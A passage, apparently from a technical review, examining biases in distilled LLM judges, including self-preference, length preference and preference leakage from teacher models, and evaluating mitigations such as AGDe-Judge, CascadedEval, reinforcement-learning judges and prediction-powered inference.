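A judge model isn't told who wrote an answer, so GPT-4's authorship can affect its choice only through the text. A useful test shows whether the judge responds to habits peculiar to GPT-4 or to qualities, such as length and fluency, that any strong model's writing has.

The simplest control is to have a second strong model, such as Claude, write bad answers from the same misleading prompts. The judge should be tested on both Claude's and GPT-4's bad answers, before and after its training on GPT-4's feedback. The figures below are invented, except the two for GPT-4's bad answers, which are close to the real ones.

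| Who wrote the bad answer | Accuracy before training | After training, if the judge likes polish | After training, if the judge likes GPT-4's habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32% | 18% | 18% |
| Claude | 33% | 19% | 33% |

If training lowers accuracy equally on both sets, the judge has learned to prefer polished answers in general. If it lowers accuracy only on GPT-4's traps, the judge has learned something specific to GPT-4. The difference between the two drops measures the effect specific to GPT-4, which is 14 − 0 = 14 points in the last column.

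The experiment should also include the reverse pairs, in which GPT-4 wrote a short correct answer and Claude wrote a long wrong one. A judge that prefers polished answers would pick Claude's, while one that prefers GPT-4's style would pick GPT-4's, as long as the short answer still sounds like GPT-4.

Another check is to train a second judge on Claude's feedback about the same pairs. If each judge is misled mainly by worse answers written by its own teacher, that would be strong evidence of teacher preference bias. Liu and colleagues say the extent of the bias with other strong teachers, such as Claude or DeepSeek, has yet to be explored.

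### Does GPT-4 favour its own answers?

Liu and colleagues attribute teacher preference bias to GPT-4's preference for its own answers. They cite earlier research for that preference and illustrate it with examples. The bias is difficult to measure because GPT-4 often does write the better answer.

To deal with this, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and had annotators choose the better answer on five criteria, such as truthfulness and overall quality. They then ran twelve judges on the pairs. When one of the answers came from a judge's own model or family, they measured how much more often that judge picked it than the annotators and unrelated control judges did.

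Nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related writer showed self-preference, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest was for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, judging GPT-4-0613's answers. Length can't easily explain this preference, because GPT-4's English answers were the shortest of the five models', averaging 200 words, and judges in this study tended to prefer longer answers.

However, how closely a judge is related to the model that wrote an answer doesn't predict the bias well. GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4-0613's by 7.0. Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own answers may be partly due to length, because they were the longest of the five in all six languages other than English. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the human labels in these comparisons are noisy.

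The bias was smallest for safety (1.7 points) and largest for naturalness (5.3) and overall quality (5.7), where a judge's preferences can affect the verdict more because there is no fact to check.

A judge model can overrate answers that are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the win rates that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, gave their own answers with the win rates from gold judgements. Both models scored themselves too high. QwQ-32B's answers were good, since every judge in the test rated them well above those of Llama-3.1-70B, but QwQ-32B still overrated them slightly.

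One explanation for self-preference is that models favor familiar text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites work linking the preference to familiarity as well as to the model's own family. If familiarity is the cause, training that makes a model's writing more predictable should also make the model favor predictable writing more when it acts as a judge.

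Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found almost no such effect. They had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories and judge pairs of them at each stage of training. The trained models' stories were more predictable, by up to 25% per token in one family, but no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story rose by a full percentage point. The trained judges also stopped reliably preferring a story to the same words in scrambled order, so they may be too weak to show what larger judges do.

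A model's preferences depend on its training data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) tested Llama models as judges of summaries and found that fine-tuning reduced their self-preference, most of all when people had written the training data. After training on human data, the smaller judge chose each writer's summaries almost exactly 50% of the time. The paper interprets this as the loss of any systematic preference, but a judge choosing at random would give the same result.

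### Do people like the same things?

A judge that shares GPT-4's preference for long, detailed answers is partly right if people prefer them too. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%, on average. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than people did.

The gap between judges and people depends on how much the answers differ in length. For overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer answer equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. The excess was largest for naturalness, at 6.5 points, and was only 1.4 points for relevance. In Hindi, people favoured the longer answer more than the judges did.

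These figures don't isolate a preference for length, since longer answers usually also contain more information. But judges and people both seem to prefer longer answers, and the judges' preference is stronger than people's when one answer is very long.

Comparing a distilled judge with people's votes, as on MT-Bench, detects only the part of its bias that people don't share. If people also overrate long answers from GPT-4, their votes will hide some of the judge's error. OffsetBias avoids this problem because its creators deliberately made one of the two answers worse. A judge could therefore do well on MT-Bench and fail on OffsetBias. Training on human votes might not help with OffsetBias either. In Zeng and colleagues' study, a model trained on people's preferences also chose the misleading answer in most adversarial pairs.

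There is much less evidence on whether people like GPT-4's formatting. On MT-Bench, people preferred GPT-4's answers in about 63% of pairs, but those answers were probably more accurate than the other chatbots', so we can't tell from the votes how much headings, lists or tone contributed.

### How preference leaks through training data

A judge can also favour answers from a model that learned from its writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the makers of Auto-J, tested this in *Preference Leakage* with three strong models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without chat training so that the copies wouldn't have already learned from another chatbot.

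This produced a GPT-4o student, a Gemini student and a Llama student from each base model. The students answered the questions in two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions), and the three strong models judged their answers in pairs.

With no human reference, the researchers looked for disagreement between two judges, each in favour of its own student. WR(*i*, *j*) is the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*. The *preference leakage score* for two models is

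$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{WR(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to student *i*, and $A_j$ is the same for student *j*.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, GPT-4o as judge gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same GPT-4o student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

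When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{WR(i,i) - WR(i,j)}{4A_i(1 - A_i)}$$

When the two students are evenly matched, the denominator is close to 1, so the score is roughly the number of points by which the two judges disagree (18.3 in the example). If one student wins 80% of the time, the denominator falls to 0.64, and the same disagreement gives a score about 56% higher. Scores from lopsided pairs therefore can't be compared directly with scores from even ones.

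The table gives the scores in percent, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added later.

| The two judges | Mistral-7B students: Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B students: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen-2.5-14B students: Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B students: AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
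| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Most scores are well above zero. The researchers ran a bootstrap test on Arena-Hard, redrawing the questions many times, and found that the GPT-4o and Gemini result was very unlikely to be chance. The exact sizes of the scores are less certain. Rewording the judges' prompt raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 28.7% to 38.7% for the Mistral students. The Mistral score for Llama and Gemini is 7.4% in the bootstrap analysis but 13.1% in the main results.

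### How much of the leak is GPT-4o's

The score combines two judges' leanings, so a high value may come mostly from one of them. To separate them roughly, suppose each judge overrates its own student by a fixed amount, whichever student it is compared with. For evenly matched students, the score for two judges is then about the sum of their amounts. Averaged over both benchmarks, the Mistral students' scores are 23.6 for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 for GPT-4o and Llama. Solving for the three amounts gives about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. The Qwen students' scores give almost the same split, at 24, 4 and −2.

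Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and measuring bias against the annotators' majority vote gave the same order, with Gemini the most biased, then GPT-4o, then Llama. The calculation gives a different amount of bias for Claude in each pairing, so its figure of 4 points for GPT-4o is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o favours its students much less than the headline score of 23.6% implies.

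Li and colleagues also measured GPT-4's bias on human-labelled pairs involving chatbots such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which were trained on the output of OpenAI's models. They calculated how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the answer it tends to favour when the other answer had won, and subtracted the rate of errors in the opposite direction. The difference was 17.8 points.

It's unclear what the 17.8 shows about GPT-4, because the paper describes the pairs in two ways. In the main text, one of the answers comes from a student of GPT-4. In the appendix, GPT-4 wrote one answer and its student wrote the other. If the appendix is right, the 17.8 measures self-preference. Noise in the labels can also produce a figure like this. If the favoured model truly wins 70% of the pairs and the labels are wrong at random 10% of the time, even a perfect judge gets about 16.

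Evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, ranks three sizes of Vicuna an average of 1.33 places higher than a leaderboard based on human votes does, and ranks GPT-4 itself one place higher. Among about 40 models, many things could cause shifts that small.

### What carries the preference

The judges didn't seem to recognise answers from their students, the models trained on their data. When asked whether an answer came from one of their students, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. But the three students' answers do differ in detectable ways, since BERT, a small model for classifying text, learned to tell them apart with 82.4% accuracy.

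To find out which features of the students' answers matter, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing stylistic habits cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% without style or formatting and hardly changed with new wording. Style and formatting seem to account for up to half of the effect. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, which makes all the answers sound more like the model that rewrote them.

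Students picked up much more of the strong model's style by imitating its answers than by learning from its choices between two answers. The average leakage score was 23.6% for the first group and 5.2% for the second. Students that only saw four example answers in their prompts showed no leakage. Distilled judges learn from both GPT-4's choices and its written feedback. If the same pattern holds for them, the feedback is more likely than the choices to cause leakage, as Liu and colleagues' runs with identical labels also suggest.

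Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming. It rose steadily with the share of the training data that the judge's model had written, with no safe threshold.

### Why smaller students leak more

Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini experiment with students from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen-3 family, the two smallest students scored 31.8% and 30.2%, and the three larger ones scored between 24.1% and 25.7%. Scores for the Llama-3 students fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. In the Qwen-2.5 family, scores peaked at 35.4% at 3 billion parameters, but the two largest students still scored lowest.

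The researchers guess, but didn't test, that small models can learn only features that recur throughout the training data, such as formatting, while larger ones also learn the content. Alternatively, small students may often give equally poor answers, leaving the judge little but style to choose by. Checking whether leakage is lower on questions that only one student gets right would help to separate the two explanations.

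If the guess is right, it is a problem for distilled judges, most of which are small models trained on the output of a much stronger one. They would tend to learn which answers GPT-4 usually praises before they learn to notice errors as it does.

### Judges that share a teacher with the models they grade

If a developer trains a chatbot on GPT-4's answers and grades it with a distilled judge such as Prometheus or JudgeLM, any preference that both models acquired from GPT-4 would raise the chatbot's score. Li and colleagues' definition of related models includes a judge that learned from the data generator's output, but their experiments covered only the reverse case, in which the generator had learned from the judge. The effect didn't weaken much over two generations of students. A student that learned from another student's answers still scored 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on whether the prompts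 were the same.

The leakage score was lower when the judge and the students' teacher were different models from the same family. It was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the judges. A developer worried about leakage could therefore reduce it by choosing a judge from an unrelated family, although weak judges may also score low because their verdicts are noisier.

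DeShong and colleagues later looked for the effect and didn't find it. They trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to coach dental hygiene students, using sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges then scored each model's feedback on 200 new scenarios. If a Claude judge favoured text from models trained on Claude's examples, its scores should have risen relative to the other judges' as the training data grew. No judge met the study's criterion for such a bias.

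The test was strict, because it counted a bias only if the gap was statistically clear in both student models. The researchers describe a null result at an earlier stage of their procedure as "no difference detected, not evidence of equivalence", and the same caution applies here. All of their students learned from Claude, so the study had no students of another teacher for comparison. Judges scored answers one at a time on a scale with few levels, which often hides a small preference that a direct comparison would reveal. No dental hygiene expert graded the answers, so the study can't show whether any judge's scores were right.

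## Making a distilled judge follow people more closely

To make a distilled judge agree more closely with people, a builder can change the teacher's labels or feedback, combine several models, or stop using the judge where it is likely to be wrong.

### Filtering the teacher's labels

Li and colleagues filtered Auto-J's training labels by discarding every pair on which GPT-4 contradicted the human label. On their own test of 1,392 human-labelled pairs, with ties counted, Auto-J agreed with people 55.0% of the time, compared with 29.8% for its 13-billion-parameter base model, 46.1% for the 70-billion version of that model, and 62.3% for GPT-4. The gain over the base model also includes whatever Auto-J learned about the task and its format, so it doesn't show how much the filter helped. The filter removes GPT-4's mistakes, but it also removes every example that could teach the judge what people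 choose when they disagree with GPT-4.

Filtering this way requires human labels. For builders without them, *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes AGDe-Judge, which uses a second, smaller model, called the *assistant*, that is less likely to favour GPT-4's writing. After demonstrating the bias towards GPT-4's writing, Liu and colleagues tested AGDe-Judge with GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B as assistants, Mistral-7B as the judge and Auto-J's pairs as the training data.

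The assistant judges every training pair again and writes its own label and feedback. Liu and colleagues then took 1,000 pairs on which the assistant and GPT-4 chose the same winner and used most of them to train a scoring model, a copy of Llama-2-7B. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so, by minimising this loss:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{M_i(r_y \mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_y \mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{M_i(r_{1-y} \mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_{1-y} \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

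Here *q* is the question, $r_y$ the labelled winner, $r_{1-y}$ the loser, $M_i$ the scoring model and $M_{\text{ref}}$ the untrained model it started from. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the training moves the model. (The paper prints the two ratios without their logarithms, which DPO normally includes.)

The trained scoring model gives each pair a margin:

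$$t = \log\frac{M_i(r_y \mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_y \mid q)} - \log\frac{M_i(r_{1-y} \mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_{1-y} \mid q)}$$

The margin, *t*, is how much more the training raised the log-probability of the labelled winner than that of the loser. If it raised the winner's by 9 and the loser's by 2, *t* is 7. If it raised them by 3 and 2, *t* is 1. Liu and colleagues keep only pairs with *t* above 5, so they would keep the first pair and drop the second. They filter both the GPT-4 labels and the assistant's labels this way.

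The scoring model learns only from verdicts on which GPT-4 and the assistant agree, so it can't correct a preference they share. If both overrate long answers, long answers will get large margins. Auto-J's pairs had already passed a human check, so this experiment doesn't show how well the filter works on raw GPT-4 labels.

### Rewriting the teacher's feedback

The assistant next rewrites GPT-4's feedback in two steps:

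$$c_a = M_a(q, r_0, r_1, w), \qquad v_a = M_a(q, r_0, r_1, v, c_a, e, o)$$

Liu and colleagues first prompt the assistant $M_a$ with *w* to list the severe flaws in the two answers, $r_0$ and $r_1$. They then give it that list $c_a$, GPT-4's original feedback *v*, the evaluation criteria and any reference answer *e*, and an instruction *o* to combine them. The result, $v_a$, replaces GPT-4's feedback. Finally, they fine-tune the judge on the remaining labels and the rewritten feedback.

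The list of flaws is meant to counter GPT-4's tendency to praise detail. In the example about essay topics, the judge preferred two well-developed debate themes. The flaw to list would be that the user hadn't asked for debate themes.

The table compares AGDe-Judge, using GPT-3.5 as the assistant, to simpler alternatives. Every row uses the same base model, and the figures are percentages. The last column shows how often the judge chose GPT-4's answer in MT-Bench pairs that included one. People chose it 62.8% of the time.

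| Training | OffsetBias | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Arena votes | Chose GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 57.1 | 83.5 | 46.2 | – |
| GPT-4's judgements | 18.2 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 58.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5's judgements | 26.9 | 69.5 | 93.1 | 56.5 | 66.5 |
| Both sets, mixed together | 19.4 | 66.5 | 95.3 | 59.8 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4's judgements, filtered by margin | 20.7 | 70.0 | 96.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
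| Two judges with averaged weights | 29.3 | 71.0 | 94.1 | 59.4 | 73.2 |
| AGDe-Judge | 39.1 | 71.5 | 94.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |

AGDe-Judge more than doubles the GPT-4-taught judge's accuracy on OffsetBias, to 39.1%, but that is still below the 50% expected from guessing. The judge picks GPT-4's deliberately bad answer about three times in five. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, rising 1.5 points on MT-Bench and falling 1.5 on RewardBench. With 1,000 pairs in each test, either difference could be due to chance.

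The last column is more encouraging. AGDe-Judge chose GPT-4's answers 6.6 points less often than the judge taught by GPT-4 alone, which closed about half the gap between that judge and people. It also didn't pick up a preference for the assistant's writing. On pairs involving GPT-3.5, it chose GPT-3.5's answer 66.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for people.

Rewriting the feedback did more to reduce the bias than filtering the labels. On OffsetBias, the judge scored 33.5% with only the rewriting, 27.4% with only the filter and 39.1% with both. On MT-Bench, filtering alone did better than rewriting alone, at 70.2% against 67.9%. How the assistant rewrote the feedback also mattered. The version that listed flaws scored 39.1% on OffsetBias, compared with 32.0% when the assistant simply rephrased GPT-4's feedback and 27.1% when it merged that feedback with its own.

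The result depends heavily on the margin threshold. Accuracy on OffsetBias was 39.1% at a threshold of 5, but 27.7% at 0 and 23.9% at 10. Liu and colleagues explain that a low threshold keeps too many bad labels and a high one leaves too little data. But they support their choice of 5 with its scores on the same tests. If they chose it for those scores, 39.1% overstates the accuracy another builder should expect.

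### Combining two teachers

Training a judge on a mix of two teachers' judgements barely helped, probably because the judge then learns from contradictory verdicts on the same pair. Liu and colleagues got better results by training a separate judge on each teacher's data and averaging the two models' weights. This raised accuracy on OffsetBias from 18.2% to 29.3%, without a scoring model or any rewriting.

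Changing the teacher may be simpler still. With Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, AGDe-Judge scored 37.3% on OffsetBias and 71.6% on MT-Bench, barely more than the 36.0% and 71.5% scored by a judge trained on Qwen's judgements alone. The extra steps helped more on other tests, raising agreement with Arena votes from 56.5% to 60.8% and accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 94.5%. A builder with limited time could start with a small open model as the teacher and add GPT-4's data only if doing so improves results on human-labelled tests.

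### Sending uncertain cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues left the judge unchanged and tried to predict where it would fail. Their method, CascadedEval, sends the half of the cases on which the distilled judge is least certain to GPT-4. It measures uncertainty from the probabilities that the judge assigns to possible next tokens as it writes its verdict:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P_t(v)\,\log P_t(v), \qquad U = \frac{H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_T}{T}$$

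Here $P_t(v)$ is the probability that the judge gives to token *v* at step *t*, $H_t$ is the entropy at that step, and *T* is the number of tokens in the output. The uncertainty *U* is the average entropy, which is low when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step. For a single-token output, the entropy would be 0.20 if the judge gave 95% to answer A and 5% to answer B, and 0.67 if the split were 60–40.

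Huang and colleagues also subtract the base model's average entropy from the judge's:

$$U_{\text{adjusted}} = U_{\text{judge}} - U_{\text{base}}$$

The difference is meant to isolate the confidence that the judge gained from its training. The subtraction didn't always help. On the half of PandaLM's test where JudgeLM was most certain, it was right on 79.76% of pairs with the subtraction and 77.96% without it. On JudgeLM's own test, it was right on 88.70% with the subtraction and 89.40% without it.

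| Judge | JudgeLM's test (GPT-4's labels) | PandaLM's test (human labels) | Auto-J's test (human labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B alone | 82.39 | 68.17 | 45.33 |
| JudgeLM 7B with CascadedEval | 84.53 | 75.08 | 54.09 |
| Auto-J 13B alone | 77.79 | 72.17 | 53.59 |
| Auto-J 13B with CascadedEval | 81.07 | 76.27 | 57.69 |
| GPT-4 alone | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.90 |

With half the GPT-4 calls, both judges came within about 3 points of GPT-4 on all of these tests, and sometimes passed it. Huang and colleagues also report large gains on SALAD-Bench, but those figures are inconsistent. Auto-J was right on 82.08% of the half it was most certain about, so even if GPT-4 got everything right on the other half, the total would be only 91%, not the reported 93.85%.

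The cascade's gains on the human-labelled tests come from GPT-4. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM agreed with people on 68.17% of cases overall and on 79.76% of the half it was more certain about, which implies 56.6% on the other half. The cascade replaced JudgeLM's verdicts on that other half with GPT-4's. This raised the total to 75.08%, which implies that GPT-4 agreed with people on 70.4% of those cases. Where GPT-4 and people disagree on them, the cascade follows GPT-4.

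Sending only high-entropy pairs to GPT-4 also can't catch mistakes that the judge makes with confidence. If training taught JudgeLM to choose GPT-4's style every time, its entropy would be low even on pairs where that choice is wrong, and those pairs would never reach GPT-4. GPT-4 might make the same mistake on them anyway.

Huang and colleagues suggest sending the least certain cases to people instead, but they didn't test it. If people labelled the half of PandaLM's test that JudgeLM was least certain about, and matched the reference on 90% of it, agreement with the reference on the whole test would be about 85%, 10 points higher than with GPT-4 labelling that half. Since OpenAI is retiring GPT-4, anyone building a judge today would have to use people or a newer model, and would need to measure how often the newer model agrees with people.

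### Training on people's choices without a teacher

With enough human labels, a builder can train a judge without a teacher model. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the judge, Con-J, learns from its own judgements. Qwen2-7B-Instruct judges each human-labelled pair eight times, and the researchers sort the judgements by whether they match the human label. All eight sometimes pick the same winner, so the model also writes one judgement after a hint naming the right winner and another after a hint naming the wrong one. DPO then trains the model to prefer judgements that match the human label over those that don't.

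The human label decides which judgements count as right, so pairs on which GPT-4 would have disagreed with people stay in the training data. The paper also argues that learning from contrasts works better than imitation. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" can be correct for one pair, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can be correct for another. A model that only imitates correct judgements may learn their shared wording without learning to check which answer has the errors.

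Con-J outperformed GPT-4o on the paper's tests of creative writing, maths and code. It was trained on about 220,000 preference samples, each labelled by one person and verified by another, whereas Auto-J was trained on 3,436 pairs. Con-J's training and test data also came from the same collections, which gives it an advantage over GPT-4o.

### Reinforcement learning from GPT-4's labels

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict matches a known label. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), this is now the dominant way to train judges that compare pairs. The paper criticizes the reward for ignoring any written feedback in the data. Ignoring it could help a builder worried about teacher preference bias, since Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4's feedback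 alone was enough to make a judge more biased.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, applied the method to JudgeLM's 100,000 training examples. Their model scores each of two answers from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points if its scores pick the same winner as GPT-4's and loses 1.5 if they don't. It can earn up to 1 more point for matching GPT-4's scores closely, and small rewards for a wide enough gap between its two scores and for the right format. The researchers also fine-tuned the same base models on the same data in the ordinary way. The table gives percent agreement.

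| Base model | Training | With GPT-4 (JudgeLM's test) | With people (PandaLM's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 72.29 | 68.50 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.58 | 70.57 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 83.72 | 77.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.85 | 63.96 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.00 | 73.57 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 83.74 | 78.28 |

The two 3-billion-parameter judges agree with GPT-4 almost equally often, but the one trained by reinforcement learning agrees with people 7 points more often. With about 1,000 test pairs, that gap is very unlikely to be chance, and the gap of nearly 5 points between the 7-billion-parameter judges probably isn't either. So judges trained on the same GPT-4 labels can match GPT-4 about equally well and still differ a lot in how well they match people. One plausible reason is that when a model has to work out its own reasons, it learns more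 about the answers and less about GPT-4's habits.

Chen and colleagues claim that even their smaller judge beats GPT-4 on PandaLM's test. They took GPT-4's score of 66.47% from an earlier paper, but Huang and colleagues measured 75.78%. The smaller judge beats that higher score by 2 points, which could be due to chance. PandaLM's developers had also removed the most contested items from the test, so these gains may not extend to pairs that people find hard to judge.

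Reinforcement learning moves a judge towards the people or model that supplied its labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded judges for matching another model, which it called the gold-standard judge, and then evaluated them by their agreement with that same model. A high score on that evaluation measures agreement with the teacher model, whatever the training method.

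A builder may still want to start a judge on a teacher's reasoning. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compared judges that first learned only labels with judges that first imitated a teacher's reasoning, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. Starting from a teacher's reasoning lowered the paper's bias score, and GPT-4o's reasoning lowered it most. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding about GPT-4's feedback, but the two papers measured bias on different tests, and the later reinforcement learning may have undone some of what the judges copied.

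### Reinforcement learning from answers with a known winner

The labels can also come from how the answer pairs are built, rather than from GPT-4 or people. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 22,000 pairs built so that one answer was worse. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer didn't reach the known solution. For 17,000 ordinary chat requests, a model produced the worse answer by writing a distorted version of the request and answering that instead. To discourage the judge from favouring one position, the researchers added a reward that it earned only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders.

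Only the maths labels can be checked in the strict sense. The chat labels record which answer was supposed to be worse, and nobody checked whether it was, so they resemble the intended scores in the Feedback Collection.

The table gives percentages. The human votes are 10,200 preferences from Chatbot Arena, and the correctness test has 12,700 pairs from benchmarks with known answers. The "R1 reasoning" models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model, using 800,000 examples of its reasoning. They were not trained specifically as judges.

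| Base model | Training | Human votes | Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 56.4 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| | R1 reasoning | 59.4 | 58.4 | 30.5 |
| | J1 | 60.3 | 59.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B | None | 65.9 | 65.7 | 48.6 |
| | R1 reasoning | 66.1 | 71.1 | 46.0 |
| | J1 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 68.0 | 76.5 | 68.9 |

J1's training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging correctness by 7 points, but its agreement with human votes by less than half a point. The training is therefore much more useful to a builder who wants a judge to catch wrong answers than to one who wants it to predict what users like.

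The human votes may not leave much room for improvement. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0%, and GPT-4o reached 67.1%. Disagreement among the voters is a likely reason that such different models all score between 66% and 68%. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report how often two voters agree on these pairs, so the highest score a judge could reach is unknown. The 8-billion-parameter judge, which had more room to improve, gained 4 points on human votes.

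No published study seems to have trained separate versions of one base model on human labels, GPT-4's filtered verdicts, its unfiltered verdicts, and checkable answers, and tested them all on the same human labels. The *JudgeLRM* comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method, and it suggests trying reinforcement learning before paying for new labels.

### Checking the judge and correcting its average

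However a distilled judge was trained, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises validating it against independent human annotations. The most useful annotations cover examples from the judge's intended use. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new chatbot gives better answers than its old one. It takes a random sample of 300 of its users' questions, and three people compare the two chatbots' answers to each, with no ties allowed. The majority vote is the human reference. The company also runs the judge and its teacher on the same pairs.

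In this invented case, GPT-4 and the people agree on 240 pairs and differ on 60. The judge matches the people on 216 of the 240 and 20 of the 60, so it agrees with the people on 236 of the 300 pairs (78.7%) and with GPT-4 on 256 (85.3%). The company should report both figures, along with the 20 out of 60, which shows that the judge usually follows GPT-4 when GPT-4 and the people disagree. If 60 disputed pairs are too few, the company can look for more and have people label them, but it should leave the added pairs out of the next step, which needs a random sample.

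To estimate the new chatbot's win rate, the company now has the judge compare the two chatbots on another 5,000 questions, and the judge picks the new one 61% of the time. On the 300 labelled pairs, the judge picked the new chatbot 180 times (60%) and people picked it 156 times (52%), so the judge overstated its win rate by 8 points.

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labelled sample to correct the judge's average:

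$$\hat\theta = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar g_N - \bar g_n)$$

Here $\bar h_n$ is the people's average on the labelled sample, $\bar g_n$ is the judge's average on the same sample, and $\bar g_N$ is the judge's average on the unlabelled items. In the basic version, λ is 1, and the corrected win rate is 52 + (61 − 60) = 53%. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best λ from the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* explains that λ is close to 0 when the judge adds no information and close to 1 when it is accurate. Here λ is about 0.56, which gives a win rate of 52.6%.

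| Estimate | New chatbot's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 pairs | 61.0% | 59.6% to 62.4% |
| People alone, 300 pairs | 52.0% | 46.3% to 57.7% |
| People and judge combined (PPI++) | 52.6% | 47.9% to 57.2% |

The judge alone gives a precise answer that is probably wrong. Its interval accounts for the limited number of questions but not for the judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found that uncorrected intervals are too narrow. The corrected interval includes 50%, so the company can't yet say that its new chatbot is better. The judge's 5,000 verdicts improved the estimate about as much as 140 more human labels would have.

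Another correction uses the judge's error rates. When the people preferred the new chatbot, the judge agreed in 136 of 156 cases (87.2%). When they preferred the old one, the judge wrongly chose the new one in 44 of 144 (30.6%). The corrected win rate is

$$\frac{0.61 - 0.306}{0.872 - 0.306} \approx 54\%$$

with an interval of about 8 points either way, much wider than the one from PPI++. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also prefers PPI++ because its estimates vary less. The method based on error rates is useful when the labelled pairs aren't typical of the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that its correction stays unbiased, under a mild assumption, even when the labelled and unlabelled data differ.

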